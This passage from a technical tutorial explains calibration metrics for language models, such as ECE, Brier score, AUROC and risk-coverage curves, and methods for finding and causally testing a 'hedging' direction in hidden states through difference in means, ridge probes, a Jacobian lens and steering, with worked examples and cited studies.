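where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right and conf_b is their average confidence. For the inflated forecaster this is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.99| + 0.4 × |0.15 − 0.80| = 0.314.

A forecaster that always reports the average accuracy as its confidence has a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) of 0, but a far more informative forecaster can score worse. In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) describe one that gives 0.75 to every right answer and 0.25 to every wrong one. It separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but its ECE is 0.25.

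A low ECE also applies only to the set of questions that produced it. If the sorting forecaster's two groups were easy and hard questions, the constant forecaster would be 30 points underconfident on the easy ones and 45 points overconfident on the hard ones. These errors cancel only because the test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones. A different mix would give a different ECE even if the model stayed the same.

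Bins can hide errors in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.55 to the group of 60 answers that is 90% right and 0.675 to the group of 40 that is 15% right. With two bins split at 0.5, all the answers fall into the upper bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. With ten equal bins, the ECE is 0.42. Nakkiran and colleagues used a smoothed version of ECE that replaces bin edges with a gradual weighting, but Subramani and colleagues show that smoothing doesn't fix the problem with constant forecasts.

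Plotting accuracy against confidence for each bin shows at which confidence levels a model is miscalibrated. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a language model's stated confidence in its predictions of real events had an ECE of 0.093. The stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5, but predictions stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. A user who acted only on confident predictions would have faced calibration errors much larger than the average of 0.093.

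### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − zᵢ)²

It is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, note that ECE lacks this property.

If all the answers in a group g have the same confidence, the Brier score splits exactly into three parts:

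Brier = Σ (n_g / N)(c_g − a_g)² − Σ (n_g / N)(a_g − ā)² + ā(1 − ā)

Here n_g is the size of group g, c_g its confidence, a_g its accuracy and ā the accuracy over all answers. The first part measures miscalibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much accuracy varies between groups, and it lowers the score. The third depends only on the model's overall accuracy.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Overall accuracy term | Brier score |
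|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sorting | 0 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.105 |
| Inflated | 0.174 | 0.135 | 0.24 | 0.279 |

The inflated forecaster has as much resolution as the sorting one, but its miscalibration outweighs that resolution, so its total is worse than the constant's. Reporting only the total would hide that its groups are useful. Totals also aren't comparable across datasets. A Brier score of 0.105 is good when 60% of answers are right but poor when 95% are right, because a constant forecast of 0.95 would then score 0.0475. Researchers should therefore report the constant's score beside their own.

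### AUROC

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or *AUROC*, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The sorting forecaster ranks the right answer higher in 54 × 34 = 1,836 of them. Another 528 pairs are ties, because both answers are in the same group. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (1,836 + 264) / 2,400 = 0.875.

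The inflated forecaster gets the same result because AUROC uses only the order of the scores. AUROC therefore also works for quantities that aren't probabilities, such as semantic entropy with its sign reversed. But a forecaster can have an excellent AUROC even when its percentages are badly wrong. Conversely, *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning models, found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

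A forecaster can also score well on AUROC while ignoring the answers. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each, and set the confidence in every answer to the chance of getting that question right. This forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.83, a Brier score of 0.17 and an ECE of about 0, though it would have given "Bournemouth" and "Poole" the same confidence. To test whether a score reflects the answer as well as the question, researchers have to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. Length can have a similar effect because wrong answers are often longer, so Braun and colleagues also report scores that control for length.

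### Risk and coverage

A *risk-coverage curve* shows what happens if a system gives only its most confident answers. Coverage is the share it gives, and risk is the error rate among them. With the answers in order of falling confidence,

risk at coverage k/N = (1/k) × (wrong answers among the first k)

The sorting forecaster has a risk of 10% at 60% coverage and 40% at full coverage. At 80% coverage it must include half of its low-confidence group, so its expected risk is about 29%. The constant forecaster's expected risk is 40% at every level of coverage. Farquhar and colleagues plot the accuracy of the remaining answers instead of the risk, and summarise it by the area under the curve. They note that this area depends more than AUROC does on the model's overall accuracy.

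The inflated forecaster has the same curve as the sorting one, so it is just as useful to someone who can choose the cutoff by looking at the results. It is much worse for someone who takes its percentages literally. Suppose acting on a right answer gains 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 3, and ignoring an answer gains nothing. By the general formula in *The ACUTE Protocol*, acting then raises the expected score only if the probability of being right is above 3/4. A user of the sorting forecaster would act on 60 answers and gain 54 − 18 = 36 points. A user of the inflated forecaster would act on all 100 and lose 60 points. A user of the constant forecaster would ignore every answer and score 0, so a forecaster that ranks answers well but gives bad percentages can be worse than one that gives every answer the same percentage.

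### Turning a projection into a probability

The projection of a hidden state h onto a direction v is their dot product, h · v. It might be −3 or 12, and its scale depends on the model, the layer and the length of v. AUROC and risk-coverage curves can use the projection directly, but ECE and the Brier score need a number between 0 and 1.

A confidence score can correlate strongly with accuracy without being calibrated. For example, scores of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 correlate perfectly with accuracies of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 but are far too high. Miao and Ungar found a correlation of 0.80 between their probe's projections and empirical accuracy and described the information as well calibrated. This correlation shows that the projections track accuracy, but establishing calibration requires a separate test.

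*Platt scaling* turns a projection s into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

The researcher chooses a and b to make the observed right and wrong answers as probable as possible. For a hedging direction, a should be negative, because answers with more hedging should be correct less often. If a = −0.4 and b = 2, projections of 0, 5 and 10 become probabilities of being correct of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12.

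*Isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that may rise but never fall, instead of an S-shaped curve. It chooses the steps to minimise the squared error Σ(f(sᵢ) − zᵢ)². A hedging projection needs its sign reversed first, so that higher scores mean less hedging. On the inflated forecaster's 100 answers, isotonic regression would turn 0.99 into 0.90 and 0.80 into 0.15, which are the sorting forecaster's numbers. Its greater flexibility makes it more likely to fit noise in a small sample. It can also give neighbouring scores the same probability, which creates ties and may change the AUROC.

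Either map must be fitted on data that isn't used in the final test. In the example just given, the ECE on those 100 answers would be 0 by construction, even if calibration on new answers were poor. A sound design uses one set of questions to find the direction, another to fit the map and a third to measure calibration, and it keeps all samples of a question in the same set. Guo and colleagues assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. If they don't, a projection that corresponds to 90% accuracy on trivia may correspond to much lower accuracy on obscure facts.

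After this step, calibration is a property of the direction and the map together, so even a useless direction can have a low ECE. If projections are unrelated to correctness, Platt scaling will set the coefficient *a* close to 0 and assign every answer a probability near the overall accuracy, as the constant forecaster does. The researcher therefore needs AUROC or resolution to show that the direction carries information.

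In *The ACUTE Protocol*, Subramani and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states of six models to predict whether answers to multiple-choice questions were right. The classifiers' average calibration error was 0.07, compared with 0.17 for the models' raw token probabilities, but simply remapping those probabilities also reduced the error to 0.07. On a score for how well confidence guides decisions at different cutoffs, the best classifier reached 0.83, compared with 0.79 for the remapped probabilities.

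Fitting a probe to outcomes lets it learn the right scale, while stated confidence usually gets no such correction. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, less than half that of the stated confidence. A fairer comparison would recalibrate both on the same data. If the gap then disappeared, the stated confidence was on the wrong scale but did not necessarily contain less information. Interventions that lower ECE by changing what the model says need the same check.

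### Calibration or faithfulness

All four scores use correctness, so they don't measure whether a model's expressed confidence matches the agreement among its sampled answers. To measure this faithfulness, a researcher can replace z with agreement, for instance by averaging |expressed confidence − agreement| over the answers.

The two standards conflict whenever agreement and accuracy differ, as with the consistently wrong "Bournemouth" answers. With 95% agreement and 60% accuracy, a faithful model would state 95% confidence and be overconfident by 35 points. Agreement was close to accuracy for Nakkiran and colleagues' base models with short answers, so those models could meet both standards.

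Which standard to use depends on the claim. Researchers who claim that hedges help users avoid mistakes have to test the hedges against correct answers. If the claim is that hedges reflect the model's internal state, they need a measure of that state, and correctness isn't one. Testing whether hedges match the internal state, called faithfulness, doesn't require an answer key, so researchers can use questions nobody has answered.

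However, agreement measures internal confidence only under an assumption. Matta and colleagues note that answers vary because words are sampled randomly, and they explicitly assume that the resulting distribution matches the model's degree of belief. But agreement also depends on temperature. Near 0, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so agreement approaches 1 even on questions where its answers were split at a temperature of 1. The same "maybe" could therefore be faithful at one temperature and unfaithful at the other, even though the model's weights haven't changed. A study of faithfulness should report its temperature and repeat the main comparison at a second one.

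## Extracting a hedging direction from hidden states

Once answers have scores for how uncertain they sound, a researcher can look for a direction in the hidden states that correlates with those scores. The four methods below need different data. They can also give different directions in the same model, because a vector that separates hedged from plain answers also reflects anything else that differs between the two groups.

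### Difference in means

The simplest recipe subtracts one average from another. Ji and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B and called the result the "verbal uncertainty feature". The steps are:

1. Ask the model many questions and tell it to hedge when it is unsure. Ji and colleagues took 10,000 training questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, PopQA and NQ-Open, which covers topics from Wikipedia.
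2. Sample several answers to each question, have a judge model score how uncertain each one sounds, and average the scores.
3. Keep the questions with the highest and lowest averages. When Ji and colleagues pooled the three sets, they kept questions scoring at least 0.9 or at most 0.05.
4. Record the hidden state at the last token of each of these questions, at every layer. At this point the model hasn't written any of its answer.
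5. At each layer, subtract the mean of the low-scoring group from the mean of the high-scoring group and divide the result by its length.

In symbols, for one layer,

d = mean(h, hedged) − mean(h, plain) and r = d / ‖d‖

where ‖d‖ is the length of d.

Suppose each hidden state has two numbers instead of thousands. Two questions that led to hedged answers produce the states (4, 1) and (6, 3), and two that led to plain answers produce (1, −3) and (3, −1).

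- The means are (5, 2) and (2, −2), so d = (3, 4).
- The length of d is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8).
- A fifth question has the state (3, 1). Its projection is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

The group means project to 4.6 and −0.4, with a midpoint of 2.1, so the fifth question, at 2.6, falls slightly on the hedged side. Steering its hidden state with a strength of 2 adds 2r = (1.2, 1.6). The new state is (4.2, 2.6), which projects to 4.6, the same as the hedged mean.

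Ji and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for their direction. For one, they plotted the hidden states on the two axes along which the states vary most, and the two groups formed separate clusters from the middle layers onwards. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because they had excluded every question with a middling score, and those questions were the most likely to fall between the clusters.

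They also computed a direction from each question set and compared the directions by cosine similarity. The similarity was high from the middle layers onwards in all three models. All three sets consist of short factual questions, so this doesn't show that the direction would be the same for medical advice or essays.

The strongest evidence comes from steering. At every token, they added a multiple of r to the hidden state:

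h ← h + α r

Larger positive values of α made the answers sound more uncertain, and larger negative values made them sound more certain. A direction extracted from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. A related test on NQ-Open steered Llama 3.1 8B only on answers that a detector had flagged as probably false. The average uncertainty score of the model's wrong answers rose from 0.37 to 0.54 with the hedging direction, but only to 0.38 with random vectors of similar size. The increase therefore depended on the direction, not just on disturbing the model.

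The same judge model chose the training examples and scored the steered answers, so its errors could have affected both steps. To check this, Ji and colleagues also steered with their direction based on typical hedging phrases, and this raised the judge's scores too.

In one of their examples, they asked the model which river bounds Manhattan along with the Hudson and the East River. With a weak push along the direction, the model said it was uncertain but still named the Harlem River. With a push ten times as strong, it said it could not verify the name. The direction thus leads from hedging to refusal, as expected, since the judge gives refusals the highest uncertainty score.

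Because the hidden state comes from the end of the question, r describes the difference between questions that lead to hedged answers and questions that lead to plain ones. Obscure questions are probably more common in the first group. Suppose in the two-dimensional example the first number tracks how obscure the question is and only the second tracks hedging. The direction (0.6, 0.8) mixes them, so a very obscure question at (7, −1) projects to 3.4 and looks hedged even though the model answers it plainly.

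### Contrasts within one question

Miao and Ungar removed the effect of the question by comparing a model's responses to the same question under different instructions. They asked models to rate, from 0 to 100, their confidence that they could solve a problem, without solving it, and repeated this under 11 framings. One framing told the model to be extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, another called it a capable problem solver, and one added no note.

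For each question, the ratings above 75 form a high group and those below 25 a low group. Questions that don't have at least one rating in each group drop out. The difference for question q is

d_q = mean(h, high ratings of q) − mean(h, low ratings of q)

and the final direction is the average of d_q over the remaining questions. It points towards confidence, so its sign has to be reversed to compare it with a hedging direction. Miao and Ungar took the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. Elsewhere they describe the groups as the top and bottom quarters of the ratings, which would contain different examples if the ratings were bunched together, so anyone repeating the work should state which split they used.

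In the two-dimensional example, suppose an obscure question has the state (5, 3) when the model gives a low rating and (5, −1) when it gives a high one. For an easy question, the states are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Subtracting the low-rating state from the high-rating state gives (0, −4) for both questions, so the first number, which tracks obscurity, cancels out.

Miao and Ungar write that the design controls for difficulty, topic and prompt framing. It does control for difficulty and topic, but the framing is exactly what varies within a question. If a hidden state is roughly a sum of parts for the question, the instruction and the confidence, then

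d_q ≈ (instruction part, high − low) + (confidence part, high − low)

The low group will consist largely of prompts with notes such as "You should be very cautious", so the direction may partly represent the presence of such a note. Averaging over questions doesn't remove this effect, because the same notes produce low ratings whatever the question. One remedy is to sample several ratings under each framing and contrast high and low ratings within the same question and framing. Another is to compute the direction without some framings and test whether it still predicts the ratings given under them.

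The method needs many prompts per question and a model that changes its confidence ratings when told to, but it doesn't need an answer key or a judge. The resulting direction represents a change in stated confidence that an instruction can produce, so it might not track the hedges the model writes without being asked to be cautious.

### Ridge regression

The first two recipes discard answers with middling scores. Regression uses all of them. It looks for a weight vector w and a constant b such that w · h + b comes close to a target y, which can be a hedging score, a stated confidence or an empirical accuracy. Ridge regression adds a penalty for large weights and minimises

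Σ (w · hᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

The direction is the probe's weight vector w divided by its length. Miao and Ungar trained such probes on hidden states from Qwen2.5 7B. On new questions, the probes explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence and up to 55% of the variation in empirical accuracy.

The penalty λ affects more than the accuracy of the predictions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain why a probe without it can find a direction that the model doesn't use. They describe the hidden states by their principal components, which are perpendicular axes along which the states vary without being correlated. The weight on each axis is then

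weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, the formula divides by the variance alone, so an axis along which the states hardly vary can get a huge weight from a tiny chance covariance.

For example, suppose there are 2,500 examples and the target has a standard deviation of 1. One axis has a variance of 4 and a true covariance of 1 with the target. Another has a variance of 0.0001 and no true relationship with the target, but its sample covariance will still be around 0.0002 by chance, since the standard error is 0.01 × 1 / √2,500.

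| Axis | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance 4, real relationship | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Variance 0.0001, chance only | 2 | 0.002 |

Without the penalty, the direction points mostly along the axis that contains only noise. A small penalty removes almost all of the direction's component along that axis and barely changes its component along the other.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with the birth years of 8,000 people. They replaced the coordinate along the probe's direction in one person's hidden state with another person's coordinate, and measured how far the predicted decade of birth was from the second person's. The squared error was 13.7 with an unpenalised probe (the same as with no replacement), 7.1 with a ridge probe, and 6.4 with a direction optimised for this test. Yet the unpenalised probe had predicted birth years better, with an error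 of 0.07 against 0.25. Part of that advantage must have been overfitting, because they measured the error on the same people used for training.

More data may not solve the problem. One experiment on a small transformer used every possible input up to a certain length, which eliminated sampling noise, but the unpenalised probe's direction was still almost perpendicular to the optimised one. These experiments concern birth years and a toy process, not hedging, but the formula applies to any target.

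It also connects ridge regression to the difference in means. As λ grows, w points more and more in the direction of the covariance between hidden states and target. If the target is 1 for hedged and 0 for plain answers, and p is the share of hedged ones, that covariance is

p(1 − p) × [mean(h, hedged) − mean(h, plain)]

So with a very large penalty, ridge regression gives the same direction as the first recipe.

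Miao and Ungar chose λ by how well the probe predicted validation data, while Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing it by the result of an intervention. Prediction is the right criterion for only reading confidence from the hidden states, but anyone who plans to steer with the direction should choose λ by how well the direction steers the model on validation questions.

What a probe's direction represents depends on what the probe was trained to predict. A probe trained on stated confidence picks up whatever predicts the number the model will give, while one trained on accuracy picks up whatever predicts a correct answer, including signs that the question is easy. The two directions can be nearly perpendicular. Calling the accuracy direction a hedging direction would be wrong without testing it on hedges.

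### Uncertainty words mapped back from the vocabulary

Braun and colleagues build directions from the vocabulary vectors of words such as "doubtful" and "unclear", without labelling any answers. To use these vectors in an earlier layer, they have to account for the layers in between.

The older *logit lens* skips those layers and applies the vocabulary vectors directly to an earlier hidden state. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that this assumes intermediate layers use the same basis as the final one. That assumption fails badly in early layers and throughout some models. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues introduced the *Jacobian lens*, which instead estimates what the remaining layers do.

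A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Here it records how much each number in the final hidden state changes when each number in an earlier one changes slightly. The slopes depend on the text, so the lens averages them over many prompts and positions, and it counts effects on later tokens as well as the current one. If J is the average, a small change δ in the earlier state changes the final state by about Jδ. The effect on the score of word a is

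u(a) · Jδ = (Jᵀu(a)) · δ

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The vector Jᵀu(a) is therefore the direction in the earlier layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce word a. (Braun and colleagues also include a scaling factor that the model applies before choosing a word.) If the later layers simply swapped the two numbers of a two-dimensional state, a word with the vector (1, 0) at the end would have the direction (0, 1) in the earlier layer.

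Computing J takes unlabelled text and no training. For Magistral, a reasoning model without a published lens, Braun and colleagues used 100 passages from Wikipedia of 128 tokens each. They then built their *U-Space* as follows:

1. Take 61 words that signal uncertainty and 348 that signal certainty from published lists.
2. Use a text encoder to assign each word to one of four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence or general uncertainty. Drop words that the model splits into several tokens.
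3. Map every remaining word back to the chosen layer and scale its vector to length 1.
4. In each category, average the uncertainty words and the certainty words separately, scale both averages to length 1, and subtract the second from the first.
5. Adjust the four resulting directions so that they are perpendicular to one another and have length 1.

The subtraction in step 4 removes what the two lists have in common, such as a formal style.

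To check that the model itself distinguishes the four categories, Braun and colleagues wrote 12 pairs of prompts for each. The prompts in a pair were identical except that only one contained the problem, and neither used words about uncertainty. The researchers computed a difference in means for each category and looked for the vocabulary words that matched it best in Qwen3.5.

| Category | Some of its words | Example of a prompt pair | Words recovered |
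|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | ambiguous, unclear | "It" could mean either of two vans, or the text names the van | ambiguous, ambiguity |
| Incompleteness | unknown, unexplained | A handling charge is missing, or it is 85 pounds | cannot, inability |
| Conflicting evidence | contradictory, inconclusive | Two records of a balance disagree, or they agree | controversial, contentious |
| General uncertainty | doubtful, dubious | A tag gives a kitten's weight as 9 kg, or as 4 kg | dubious, suspicious |

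The best match for each category had a cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with about 0.06 for random directions. The match is clear, but most of each difference is something other than the best-matching word. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence also overlap, with pairwise cosines of 0.51 to 0.65. The directions in the finished U-Space are perpendicular only because step 5 makes them so.

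To read a hidden state, Braun and colleagues scale it to length 1 and project it onto the four directions. This gives one number per category. They scale these four numbers so that their squares add up to 1, call the results a₁ to a₄, and compute

score = √ Σ [ln(1 + exp(2aₖ))]²

The logarithm keeps every term positive, so leaning away from ambiguity can't cancel leaning towards incompleteness. The score is 2.63 for a state that leans equally towards all four categories, 2.44 for one that leans towards only one, and 0.63 for one that leans equally away from all four.

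The second scaling removes the size of the projection, so a state with almost no component in the U-Space can still get the highest score if that small component points in the right direction. The score measures the balance between doubt and certainty, not the amount of either. Braun and colleagues multiply this score by the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities to get their final estimate, which predicted errors better than the methods they compared it with.

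Adding single U-Space directions to the hidden states also made models hesitate, even on simple questions. This is useful evidence that the directions affect the output, but the method itself ties them to particular words. The directions represent a tendency to use words about doubt, now or later in the text. A model could have that tendency because it is unsure or because it is writing about a controversial subject. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that the lens mostly works with single tokens, which rules out phrases such as "I'm not sure" as starting points.

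### Position, layer, sample and scale

Each recipe leaves choices that can change the direction. Four of the studies made them differently:

| Study | Where it reads the hidden state | Layers | Size of the steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Last token of the question | 15 to 31 in Llama 3.1 8B | Varied in the steering tests; when correcting answers, set for each question up to a limit for each model |
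| Kumaran and colleagues | Several positions, compared | Each tested separately | 6% or 15% of the hidden state's length |
| Miao and Ungar | Last token of the prompt | 24 in Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 75% of the average length in their main tests |
| Braun and colleagues | End of the model's reasoning | Two-thirds of the way through | A fraction of the hidden state's own length |

A probe that reads the hidden state after the answer may detect the word "maybe" in the preceding text. To study what leads to a hedge, the researcher has to read the state before the hedge appears. It also helps to read the state at the same token in every example, such as the colon after "Answer". If hedged examples more often end in a question mark and plain ones in a full stop, the direction will partly encode punctuation.

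The middle layers of the network are a good place to start looking for a hedging direction. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used hidden states to predict whether an answer was correct. The best layer was 46 to 75% of the way through the network in the eight models with at least a billion parameters, but at the end in three smaller GPT-2 models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports a similar range for the Jacobian lens, which gave its most informative results at about 38 to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

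The direction that best separates two groups may be poor at steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared several directions for predicting and steering which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B would follow. The difference in means separated the cases best, but steering with it raised the target behaviour only to 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. An average of several probes at the same layer raised it from 0.132 to 0.530. Although the paper did not study hedging, its results are a good reason to test separately how well a direction detects hedging and how well it steers it.

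A few examples may be enough to find a rough direction. Kumaran and colleagues used 25 answers that the model had rated "almost certain" and 25 it had rated "no chance". In GPT-2, Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labelled examples, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100, using only the distance to the two group means. A simple check is to compute the direction separately on two random halves of the questions and report the cosine between the results. Repeating the calculation with shuffled labels gives a baseline for that cosine. This is more realistic than the typical cosine of about 0.016 between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, because hidden states vary much more along some axes than others, so unrelated differences can align more closely.

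The labels can also use different confidence scales. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) elicited confidence on three scales: 0 to 9, 1 to 100, and low, medium or high. On competition mathematics, the model's proposed answers were ranked in nearly the same order on all three, with average rank correlations of at least 0.932 in each of three models.

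The effect of a steering strength depends on the size of the hidden states. Ji and colleagues scaled every direction to length 1 and found that Qwen2.5 responded much less to the same strength than the other two models. They attribute this to its larger hidden states, relative to which a vector of length 1 is a smaller change. Expressing the strength as a fraction of the average hidden-state length, as Miao and Ungar do, makes models easier to compare. Some of their interventions were large by this measure. The added vector was up to three-quarters as long as a typical hidden state in their main tests, and up to twice as long when they later worked out which strength produces which stated confidence.

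If a researcher divides each coordinate of the hidden states by its standard deviation before ridge regression, coordinates that hardly varied now vary as much as the rest, and the ridge penalty does less to keep the probe from relying on them. The probe's weights then apply only to the rescaled states, so the researcher has to divide each weight by the same standard deviation before using it on the original hidden states.

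All these choices should be made on a validation set. A researcher who tries 32 layers, three positions and five penalties has 480 candidates, and the best of them will score well partly by luck. Miao and Ungar chose the layer, position and strength on validation questions and ran the final test on other questions. Braun and colleagues decided in advance to use the layer at two-thirds of the depth of every model. To measure how much their selection had mattered, Cho and colleagues chose the layer and the number of dimensions again inside each training split. Their scores changed by only 0.005 in one model and 0.026 in another, but they had fewer options to choose from than a steering study usually does.

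### Is one direction enough?

Ji and colleagues conclude that a single direction controls how uncertain a model sounds. Their steering results show that one direction per layer is enough to change the wording, but not that it is the only one, because a difference in means always produces exactly one vector, even if the hedged answers include several kinds. Ji and colleagues also used a separate direction for each of about a dozen or more layers.

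Other directions can also affect hedging. Nikas and colleagues steered a model with a direction for ambiguity while it answered a question about when the current Dalai Lama was born. The model had said there was no ambiguity without steering, but now it called the phrasing slightly ambiguous because different people had held the title. A direction based on general hedging scores might not distinguish this expressed uncertainty about the phrasing from a lack of knowledge.

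Work on correctness seems to contradict the idea of a single direction more directly. In a study of 11 models, Cho and colleagues predicted correctness best using between 2 and 8 dimensions of the hidden states, and adding more made the predictions worse. In GPT-2, the AUROC fell from 0.76 with 3 dimensions to 0.62 with 32. A separate method, which swapped parts of the hidden states of correct and incorrect answers, located the effect in at most five dimensions.

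The findings conflict less than they seem to. Cho and colleagues assigned each answer to the closer of two group means within the 2 to 8 dimensions, which worked almost as well as a trained probe. This classification depends only on an answer's position along the line joining the two means, so it uses a single direction. The extra dimensions improve the estimate of that direction. They don't have to represent separate kinds of uncertainty, and Cho and colleagues leave open what each one represents.

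*Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) provides evidence for several kinds of uncertainty. Cohen et al. trained probes on 16 question sets to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Directions from different sets were nearly perpendicular, and most probes did little better than chance on other sets. However, probes trained on three sets of mathematics problems worked on each other's sets, as did some probes trained on sets of factual questions.

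Perpendicular probes are weak evidence that two datasets lack a shared signal, since noise along axes with little variation can make the probes point in different directions even if the signal is there. Poor results on a new dataset are stronger evidence, but Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, which also falls when the direction is right and only the cut-off is wrong. Cho and colleagues used AUROC, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, and probes trained on one dataset still scored only 0.39 to 0.66 on others.

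Training a single probe on several datasets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The datasets might share a direction that is hard to find from one dataset alone. Or the probe might add up several unrelated directions, one for each dataset, and do reasonably well on all of them. Training on all but one dataset and testing on the one left out would distinguish between these explanations.

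How well a correctness probe transfers between question sets may also depend on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred probes between three question sets. In a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In Gemma and Qwen models, they did worse on average than that guess.

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different targets. Ji and colleagues' direction for hedging carried over between question sets, and so did Miao and Ungar's direction for stated confidence. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction extracted from mathematics problems moved average stated confidence on TriviaQA from 6% at the strongest negative setting to 77% at the strongest positive one, but in Qwen2.5 7B the range was only 53% to 64%. Directions for correctness carried over much less well. This could be because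 a model uses much the same wording for every kind of doubt, while the signs of an upcoming mistake differ between subjects. These tests don't establish that, because the hedging studies mostly tested whether a direction could steer the model's output, while the correctness studies tested whether it could predict correctness.

A researcher can test whether one direction is enough to predict hedging by removing it from every hidden state,

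h′ = h − (h · r) r

and training a new probe on what is left. If the new probe still predicts hedging on unseen questions, the first direction didn't contain all the information. Repeating this shows how many directions it takes before prediction fails. After Miao and Ungar removed ten directions for stated confidence, a new probe could explain almost none of its variation, which puts the number at ten or fewer in that model.

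## Testing whether the direction causes what the model says

A probe can predict hedging accurately from information the model never uses. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and obscure questions raise the first. Later layers use only the second to choose between "maybe" and a plain answer. If the model usually hedges on obscure questions, a probe can predict the hedges from the first number alone. Raising that number would change the probe's prediction but not the model's wording.

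*Understanding AI from the Inside* gives three reasons why an accurate probe doesn't establish a cause: the probe may rely on such correlations, later layers may ignore the information it finds even when that information concerns the property itself, and a very flexible probe can fit noise. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions. So accuracy alone can't identify which direction the model uses, if it uses any of them.

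*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites experiments that removed the information a probe had found and then measured how well the model did its task. The probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much the removal mattered. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found mismatches between what probes could read and what affected the model's answer. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens that showed the objects, but replacing those tokens' hidden states did not change the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them did change the answer, although probes could read little about the count there. A low probe score is therefore no reason to skip a position when testing for causes.

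### Five interventions and their controls

Five interventions can test whether a model uses a direction or a hidden state, and each needs its own control.

| Intervention | What a change in the output shows | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Steering: add a direction to the hidden state | The direction can influence the output | Random directions of the same length, plus checks on fluency and accuracy |
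| Patching after corruption: damage the input, then restore one hidden state | The state carries enough information to bring back part of the output | Restore an adjacent token instead |
| Mean ablation: replace a state with its average over many examples | The output normally depends on what was specific to that state | Replace an adjacent token's state |
| Swapping: insert the state from another question | Something in the state carries over to the new question | Swap states between questions with the same confidence |
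| Blocking attention: stop one token from receiving information from another | Information travels along that route | Block the route to an adjacent token |

Steering is the most common of these tests and the easiest to overinterpret. A strong push in almost any direction can disturb a model, and disturbed text may contain more hedges. Researchers can test for this by steering with random vectors, and Ji and colleagues found that their hedging direction had a much larger effect than random vectors did. Steering can also change the answer. If it replaces "Bournemouth" with a city that the model gives less often, a new "maybe" could result from the changed answer. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the answer and asking for a confidence rating, but this tests stated confidence instead of hedges in free text.

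### Where stated confidence forms in Gemma 3

Kumaran and colleagues used all five interventions on Gemma 3 27B to test whether the model computes its confidence only on request or has already done so by the end of its answer. The model answered questions from TriviaQA. A line break followed each answer, before any request for a rating. The instructions after it listed ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and ended with a colon.

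The steering vector came from 50 correct answers with the highest or lowest confidence ratings, so it represents a difference in ratings and not in correctness. Adding it at the line break raised the ratings and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35, which suggests that confidence forms at the line break and reaches the final colon afterwards. Steering at two control positions, the token after the line break and an earlier colon in the instructions, had no effect. The controls did not include random vectors. A general disturbance would be unlikely to raise ratings when the vector is added and lower them when it is subtracted, but steering with random vectors at the line break would show more directly how specific the effect is to this direction.

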